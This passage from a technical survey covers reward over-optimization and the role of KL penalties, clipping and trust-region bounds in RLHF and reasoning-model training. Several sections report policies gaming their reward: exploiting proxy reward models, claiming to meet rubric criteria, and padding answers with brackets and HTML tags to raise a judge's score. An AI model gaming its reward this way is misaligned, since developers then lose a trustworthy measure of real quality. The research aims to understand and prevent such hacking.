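One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one scored highest by a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. But individual questions don't follow the curve closely, and the answer to this one with the highest proxy score among 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55.

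Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold reward can't explain the decline, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold reward, though the gold reward would rise by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

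None of these PPO runs had a reference penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noted that PPO's step limit slows the drift from the starting model, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit reference penalty, though they did not know why.

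Their formula also suggests that collecting new labels helps. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is b d ln k higher than with a single stage. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up.

The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model. The experiments therefore don't measure how its scores differ from what people want, and the gold model may share some of the proxies' errors.

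### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for an idealized case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. For a KL divergence of at most K,

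gain in true reward ≤ s √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, the reference policy doesn't depend on the rewards, so an inequality for KL divergence limits the gain to K/t + ts²/2 for every t > 0. The minimum over t is s√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so on average the policy can't do better than the best relevant response among those 2M.

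The bound on the gain stops rising once the divergence reaches about ln(1 + 2pM) nats. For M = 300,000 comparisons, that point is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is (p = 0.001). The bound limits only gains, so it doesn't rule out losses at smaller divergences.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%. The results clearly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but they support the square root less strongly. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of samples from the reference model, and did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

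### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero. The result requires the error in the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

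The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of all responses with an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. It scales down the probabilities of all other responses slightly. The average error rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of responses now has an error above t. If q(t) was the original probability of those responses, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / q(t) )

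With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows. For example, if q(t) = t⁻³ and c = 10, the new policy is about 0.15 nats from the reference at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats from it at t = 1,000,000. The average error rises by at least 10 in both cases.

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its mean by at most about 0.012. The policy therefore can't be much better or worse than the reference, despite its huge proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that the construction also works for language models, where a policy can assign any desired probabilities to complete responses. Since the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, no penalty weight β rules out such policies.

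Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality are much less harmful. If true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises the true reward without limit. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. If the proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

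To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. On random tokens, one model's scores also looked normal, while the other's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could use to raise its average score much with a small KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

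These tests make the extreme case unlikely for those two models. But they measured scores rather than errors, and samples provide little evidence about very rare responses. The errors are probably not independent of quality, since independent light-tailed errors would not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect reward models works.

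### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on human comparisons. It starts from the closed form of the penalized optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses. Let y₁ be the response they preferred and y₂ the other one. DPO minimizes the average of ln(1 + e^(−m)), where

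m = β ln( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy's log ratios in place of the scores. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. It therefore has no rollout policy and no step limit, and it keeps only the coefficient β from the reference penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether DPO over-optimizes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, the win rate often peaked a quarter of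 the way through the first pass over the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues proposed for PPO also fit these curves. IPO, one of the related methods, was less prone to over-optimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues explained that comparisons leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the second over the first. The loss is lowest when the first two responses are equally likely. The policies (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore both minimize it, although the second puts almost all its probability on a response that nobody has judged.

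### Replacing KL with a stronger distance

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that KL divergence is the wrong distance for limiting reward errors. Suppose a reward model has an average squared error of ε² on responses from the reference policy. For any other policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average absolute error under π ≤ ε √( 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref) )

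where χ²(π‖π_ref), the chi-squared divergence, is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under π, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small when a few ratios are enormous. In the heavy-tail example with t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence was about 0.0003 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100 million.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces each log ratio, ln z, with z + ln z, which corresponds to penalizing both the χ² and the KL divergence. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimum under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

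An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response with a true reward of 0.5 half the time. When the example's size parameter is 1,000, two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each. One has a true reward of 1, and the other has a true reward of 0, like all remaining responses. The data include neither rare response, and the reward model swaps their rewards. With β = 0.05, the optimum under a KL penalty gives the bad rare response a probability of 96%, and the true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Under the combined penalty with the same β, that probability is 0.5% and the true reward rises to 0.50. A KL penalty can also work here, reaching 0.43 with β = 0.1, but its success depends much more on the choice of β.

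χPO also has a guarantee for the true reward. With high probability, and if β is chosen well, its shortfall against any comparison policy π\* is at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( (1 + χ²(π\*‖π_ref)) × ln N / n )

for n comparisons and N candidate policies, where V limits the rewards that those policies imply. The reference has a χ² divergence of zero from itself, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference.

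The theorem assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and follow the standard model of human preferences, that the best penalized policy is among the candidates, and that training minimizes the loss exactly. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β also depends on unknown quantities.

In experiments with a model of 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o judged summaries against a baseline:

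| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally at the standard setting in the first row. χPO is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training, although its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05.

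### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, did not assume that the reward comes from human comparisons. They assumed only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ > 0 under the starting policy. If both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) )

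This guarantees improvement in the true reward, but only under a demanding condition. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain can be at most √χ². The guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − ρ²) of that maximum, which is 87% for ρ = 0.5 and 44% for ρ = 0.9. Checking this requires an estimate of ρ, and therefore some information about the true reward.

The χ² divergence in the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps, so that the policies visit very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a proxy that counted the cost of insulin led the policy to give slightly less insulin at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the whole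 response as one action, so comparing visit frequencies gives the same divergence as comparing action probabilities.

They trained policies with different penalties and reported the median true reward for the best penalty weight. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

| Penalty | Chatbot | Diabetes treatment (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
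| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² on states and actions | Same as χ² on actions | −47.6 |

In diabetes treatment, including the states led to a large improvement, while leaving them out led to none. Including them could also matter for language models that use tools over many steps. For the chatbot, the KL and χ² penalties both prevented a large loss, and the difference between them was smaller than the spread between training runs.

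### AI judges and rubrics

Many newer training runs use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric (a list of criteria to check). *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the true reward plus bias and noise, the same split between true reward and error used above. In this setting, reward hacking means that training increases the bias while the true reward stagnates or falls.

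Researchers typically look for reward hacking by grading the same responses with a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and checks whether the two scores diverge, which a constant bias in either judge cannot cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. Such panels are still imperfect, although the three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

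Policies can exploit rubrics by simply claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a stage of training at which, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses received full marks. On those prompts, the rubric score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The evidence on whether KL penalties stop policies from hacking AI judges is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model. According to a stronger judge, every policy hacked the training judge in much the same way, with or without a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented severe hacking on school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise a small judge's score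 by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early while the score kept rising. A penalty on the size of the gradient worked better than the KL penalty.

### The case for the KL penalty

The KL penalty's successes are compatible with the finding that it acts like early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues and the mathematics experiment compared the penalty with training that had continued well past the best point. A penalty can prevent the decline after that point even if it doesn't raise the peak. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports another such decline, in which a model trained to avoid false statements with a penalty weight of only 0.001 learned to give brief, uninformative answers.

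Early stopping is also hard to do well when the true reward is too expensive to measure throughout training. A penalty limits the drift automatically and, as in the GPT-2 experiments, helps keep the text fluent, but someone still has to choose its weight. Laidlaw and colleagues could pick the best weight because their experiments had a stand-in for the true reward, whereas developers usually have only a limited number of human judgments.

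## 2024 to 2026: changes to clipping and KL penalties in reasoning models

InstructGPT's training combined clipping, a learned value function and a KL penalty toward the starting model. From 2024 on, developers weakened or removed each of these, especially when training models to reason through math and programming problems. A program can check the answers to many such problems, so training on them needs no learned reward model.

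### REINFORCE revisited

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO guards against a danger that is rare in language model training. A robot policy usually starts out random, and one bad update can ruin it. Fine-tuning starts from a capable model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so large and noisy updates are less likely. The researchers therefore returned to REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. For a prompt x and a response y, its update follows

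(R(x, y) − b) ∇ln π(y|x)

Here R is the reward minus the KL penalty, and b is a baseline such as the average reward so far. The whole response counts as one action, so REINFORCE needs no value function. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and sets the baseline for each response to the average reward of the others.

Ahmadian and colleagues first took PPO apart. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and training went slightly better without it, if anything. They then compared complete methods on models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results against reference texts:

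| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The token-level policy gradient is PPO without clipping or importance ratios, and with advantages based on the response's actual score. It beat PPO in every column, but the 20-point gap for Llama probably overstates the difference. PPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests this PPO run went badly.

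The low clipping rate also means that the policy was already moving slowly, so these experiments show only that clipping adds little when updates are small. Ahmadian and colleagues kept the reference penalty, which they considered crucial for coherent text.

### GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has no value function, which is usually a second network about as large as the policy. For each question, the model writes a group of responses with rewards r_i, and every token of response i gets the same advantage:

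A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Apart from a constant factor, the numerator is RLOO's advantage. The training objective is the average over responses of

(1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( w_t A_i, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β ( u_t − 1 − ln u_t ) ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens, w_t is the importance ratio and u_t is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. The last bracket estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. InstructGPT had subtracted its KL penalty from the reward, but DeepSeek moved it into the loss to keep the advantages simple.

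*DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and took only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from checkable rewards without first imitating example solutions, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper gives a further reason for moving the KL penalty out of the reward, where it adds up over tokens and can discourage long responses. It also reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly caught up at λ = 1, where the advantage estimates depend least on the value function. Errors in the value function may therefore also explain some of PPO's poor results in *Back to Basics*.

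The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used a clipping parameter ε of 10, which permits probability ratios from −9 to 11. Ratios are never negative, so the lower limit never applies, and the upper limit takes effect only after a token has become eleven times as likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a smaller ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable. The KL penalty toward the reference model was also weak, with β = 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

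### The gradient of the wrong divergence

GRPO estimates KL(π‖π_ref) as u − 1 − ln u, where u is π_ref/π for the sampled token. The estimate is correct on average because u averages 1 when tokens are sampled from π, and the average of −ln u is the KL divergence. It is also never negative and usually varies less than −ln u alone.

Its gradient is wrong, however, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed. The policy affects the KL divergence both through the log ratio of each token and through how often each token comes up. When a program differentiates the estimate for tokens it has already sampled, it accounts only for the log ratios. The result is

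(1 − u) ∇ln π

The term ∇ln π averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. With u = π_ref/π, averaging −u ∇ln π over those tokens is the same as averaging −∇ln π over tokens sampled from the reference model, which gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) rather than KL(π‖π_ref).

This changes the best policy. In the background section's three-action example, the difference is small at β = 1 but large at β = 0.05, where the two unrewarded actions have a combined probability of about 5 in a billion under the intended penalty and 3.4% under the accidental one. The accidental penalty preserves alternatives better, but the exponential formula for the optimum no longer applies.

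If the loss uses the plain log ratio, ln(π/π_ref), as its KL estimate, the penalty adds noise but no pull toward the reference policy, because its gradient averages zero. Half the squared log ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it has the right gradient for a single token. For a whole response, that gradient is incomplete because it omits the effect of early tokens on later ones. Tang and Munos found such losses in popular open-source training code.

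Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much this matters. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using fresh data for each update:

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ln(π/π_ref) | Correct gradient, stable | Zero gradient on average, unstable |
| u − 1 − ln u | Wrong gradient, collapse | Wrong gradient, stable |

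The correct version of the KL penalty, which InstructGPT used, also produced better models on mathematics and college science questions, though GRPO's version was still stable.

The collapse has a plausible mathematical explanation. For a single token, subtracting u − 1 − ln u from the reward amounts to penalizing KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). The two divergences nearly cancel close to the reference, so the penalty barely pulls the policy back. Farther away, the difference can fall without limit as the policy's probability for a token that the reference model uses approaches zero, so the penalty can push the policy away from the reference.

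GRPO's KL estimate can also be unstable when used in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimates in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text at once, and training was stable only with the squared log ratio.

### Why dropping the reference penalty looked safe

Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that models trained with checkable rewards don't need the KL penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only for responses similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near such responses. A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so a gain in measured reward is still a gain in correct answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires.

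*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives another reason to drop the KL penalty. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so it makes little sense to penalize that movement.

A rule-based reward is reliable only for what the rule checks. A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and an incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one response, which the accuracy reward did not prevent. DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language when training DeepSeek-R1, although this slightly reduced performance.

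DeepSeek also still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, since longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. If β was still 0.001, this limit probably offered more protection than the KL penalty, because the intended penalty would allow a one-point lead in reward to multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

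### DAPO and a higher upper limit

DAPO has no reference penalty and changes the clipping interval from 0.8–1.2 to 0.8–1.28:

min( w_t A_i, clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.28) A_i )

In early runs with standard clipping, the model's responses to the same question soon became nearly identical. *DAPO* attributes this to the upper limit on the probability ratio, which hardly affects likely tokens but holds back rare ones. Raising that limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.0128 in one update instead of 0.012. If the token rises to the limit in ten successive updates, it reaches 0.118 instead of 0.062. *DAPO* kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of some tokens to zero.

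In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping has a more basic flaw, which is that the ratio is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the total has moved, yet the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clipping interval. Raising the upper limit gives rare tokens more room to grow but doesn't prevent large shifts like the second one.

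*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets DAPO's clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.28 as a limit on KL divergence, because the two endpoints are almost equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. But the log ratio of one sampled token is a very rough estimate of the divergence over the whole vocabulary.

DAPO's developers tested their changes by adding them one after another to GRPO, using a model with 32 billion parameters:

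| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses that exceed the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only questions with both right and wrong responses | 50 |

The higher limit accounts for 2 of the 20 points, less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Most of the gain came from changes to the data and rewards. The table has no row for removing the KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether that helped.

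### Dr. GRPO and hidden weights

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference penalty, but their method, Dr. GRPO, keeps the clipping rule. It removes two divisions from GRPO, which changes how much each response counts.

Dividing by response length gives each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. This encourages long wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues suspected that it explains part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

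The other is the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives more relative weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the average absolute advantage is 0.66 after the division, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the figures are 0.22 and 0.50. The division therefore raises the relative weight of the group with seven correct answers, but that group still counts for less overall than the evenly split one, although its single wrong answer gets an unusually large advantage of −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect when it describes the formula as loudest for questions that are almost decided.

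Dr. GRPO uses r_i minus the group mean as the advantage and doesn't divide by length. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it kept wrong answers from growing longer while maintaining reasoning performance. Any gain in accuracy seems small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%, and two runs with Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

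### CISPO and GSPO

Two other methods from 2025 change the step limit itself. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, addresses the same problem as DAPO's higher limit: rare tokens that matter for reasoning lose their gradient. It caps the importance ratio but never drops a token. For a cap c, each token contributes

min(w_t, c) A_i ∇ln π(y_t|s_t)

where the program treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose a token in a good response has become three times as likely. PPO's gradient for it is zero, while CISPO keeps pushing it up with a weight of c. The cap limits the strength of each push but not how far the policy can move, and Qi and colleagues object that CISPO completely ignores the trust region.

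GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for its length:

s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

GSPO replaces w_t in PPO's clipped objective with s, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it clips either all of a response or none of it. Cai and colleagues describe it as PPO's rule applied to complete responses. This matches the reward, which is also given for the whole response.

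Averaging makes s insensitive to single tokens. In a 1,000-token response, one token that becomes 100 times as likely raises s only to 1.0046 if the others don't change. Increases and decreases also cancel, so if half the tokens double in probability and the rest fall by half, s is exactly 1. But if every token has a ratio of 1.01, so s is only 1.01, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. GSPO therefore needs a much narrower interval than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2 to limit the policy.

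### The same weights, different probabilities

An importance ratio is correct only if it uses the probability each token had when it was sampled. In large-scale training, one program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Inference software such as vLLM is built for speed, and it rounds numbers and combines calculations differently from training software such as Megatron-LM. The same weights therefore give slightly different probabilities in the two programs, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even before the first gradient step.

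Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list three causes:

- Software. Programs use different number formats and different code for the same calculation.
- Expert routing. Many large models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses, and the token's probability can then jump.
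- Stale data. To save time, some systems keep generating responses with old weights while training continues.

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of software by running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same weights in both. The ratios varied widely for unlikely tokens, while the total variation distance was much more stable.

PPO's clipping does not reliably filter out such errors. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the response was bad, the minimum of PPO's clipped and unclipped terms is the unclipped one, and the numerical error produces a very large gradient. Li and colleagues describe this case but mistakenly swap the two probabilities, which would make the ratio about 0.001.

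Small errors matter too, because they add up. If the log ratio of each token has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total log ratio of a 10,000-token response has an error with a standard deviation of 1. An error of that size makes the ratio for the whole response wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Some programs recalculate the old probabilities with the training software. This hides the error because all ratios then start at 1, but the denominator is no longer the probability with which the data were sampled.

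Several groups, including Yao and colleagues, diagnosed the mismatch between training and inference software in 2025 and proposed remedies. Truncated importance weights multiply each token's gradient by the training software's probability divided by the inference software's, up to a cap. Routing replay records which experts the model used during generation and makes the training software reuse them. Qi and colleagues recommended the number format FP16 over the more common BF16 because it has smaller rounding errors, storing 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 7. Neither routing replay nor FP16 helps with stale data.

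Shah and colleagues found that a reference penalty can stabilize training when responses come from much older versions of the policy, so the penalty can be useful even when the rewards are exact.

### Published recipes

The published settings differ widely, even among methods that share PPO's clipped objective:

| Training run | Gradient steps per batch | Permitted ratios | Reference penalty β |
|---|---|---|---|
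| InstructGPT (2022) | 8 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | 1 | No effect | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage (2025) | 16 | Up to 11 | 0.001, with resets |
| DAPO (2025) | 16 | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |

The values of β are not directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales and GRPO divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation.

Later projects have often adopted DAPO's choices. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both omit the reference penalty to encourage exploration. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still presented Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the standard fixes for GRPO.

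Much less is known about the strongest models. *DAPO* stated in March 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. The current version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper gives its clipping and KL settings, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about theirs, so outsiders can't tell which step limit or reference penalty, if any, they use in training.

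## 2025 and 2026: improvement bounds for whole responses

The training recipes for reasoning models had no improvement guarantee that applies to text. Text generation usually has no discount, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the trust region from the 2015 bound then contains only the old policy. Two groups therefore derived bounds that replace 1/(1 − γ) with the response length. For responses of a few thousand tokens, these bounds guarantee improvement only for very small updates. The methods published with the bounds or soon after use much larger updates, and are supported by experiments rather than by the bounds.

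### An exact identity

Suppose a response has T tokens and gets one reward R at the end, whose absolute value is at most ξ. Let w_t be the importance ratio of token t. The product of all the token ratios is the ratio for the whole response, so

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = average of R × (w₁w₂…w_T − 1)

where the average runs over responses from the rollout policy, π_old. The surrogate objective treats the token ratios separately and predicts a gain of

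S = average of R × Σ (w_t − 1)

By expanding the product one token at a time, Qi and colleagues show that

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = S − Δ

Δ = average of R × Σ (w_t − 1)(1 − w_{t+1}…w_T)

Each term of Δ multiplies the change at one token by the change in everything that follows it. Nothing follows the last token, so it adds no error.

For example, suppose a response has two tokens, the model gets each right with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 only if both are right. An update raises both probabilities to 0.6. The expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. Both ratios in a correct response are 1.2, so S is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10. The surrogate misses 0.01 because it adds the effects of the two changes separately and omits their interaction.

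### A penalty that grows with the square of the length

Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any state. The average of |w_t − 1| is twice the total variation distance at token t, so it is at most 2D. Over the T − t tokens that follow, the distances can add up, so the second factor in Δ averages at most 2(T − t)D. Multiplying the two limits and summing over all tokens gives the bound of Qi and colleagues:

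J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ S − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

In the two-token example, D is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.04, so the bound guarantees a gain of 0.06. As responses get longer, the bound soon stops guaranteeing any gain. Suppose a response needs 100 correct tokens, and an update raises the probability of getting each one right from 0.99 to 0.995. The expected reward rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.18, but the penalty is 0.50.

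Li and colleagues give an example with a more realistic length of 4,096 tokens. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats per token and the reward is between 0 and 1, the classical bound limits the surrogate's error to 1,677. They consider such bounds acceptable for control tasks with about 100 steps, but with the same KL divergence per step, the bound for 100 steps is 0.99, almost the whole range of rewards.

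The surrogate gain S can be at most 2ξTD, so the bound can be positive only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For 4,096 tokens, that limit is about 0.00024, so an update could raise a token's probability from 50% to only about 50.02%.

The factor T − t in the proof also gives early tokens more weight. If the distance is the same at every token, the first 29% of the response accounts for half of the penalty. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this in training by setting stricter limits on early tokens and a budget for accumulated drift. *Stale but Stable* (2026) starts from the same identity to set trust regions for data from older versions of the policy.

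### The cost of an exact ratio

The error Δ arises because the surrogate uses a separate ratio for each token. As *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, a token ratio corrects the choice of the next token, but the text before that token still comes from the old policy. The ratio for the whole response corrects both, so the estimate has no systematic error at any response length.

However, its variance grows exponentially with the length of the response. Li and Liu, in a blog series on why training collapses, put the variance on the order of (1 + χ²)^T, where T is the number of tokens and χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence between the two policies at any token. If χ² is 0.001 at every token, the squared ratio for one token averages 1.001. For a response of 4,096 tokens it averages 1.001⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 60, so 1,000 responses give about as much information as 17 sampled from the new policy.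 For 16,384 tokens the average is about 13 million, and a few responses with huge ratios determine the whole update.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes an intermediate option, the product of the ratios up to and including the current token. This corrects for the old policy having generated the text before each token, but the final reward still reflects how the old policy finished the response.

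| Ratio applied to a token | What it corrects | Average squared ratio at χ² = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own | The choice of that token | 1.001 |
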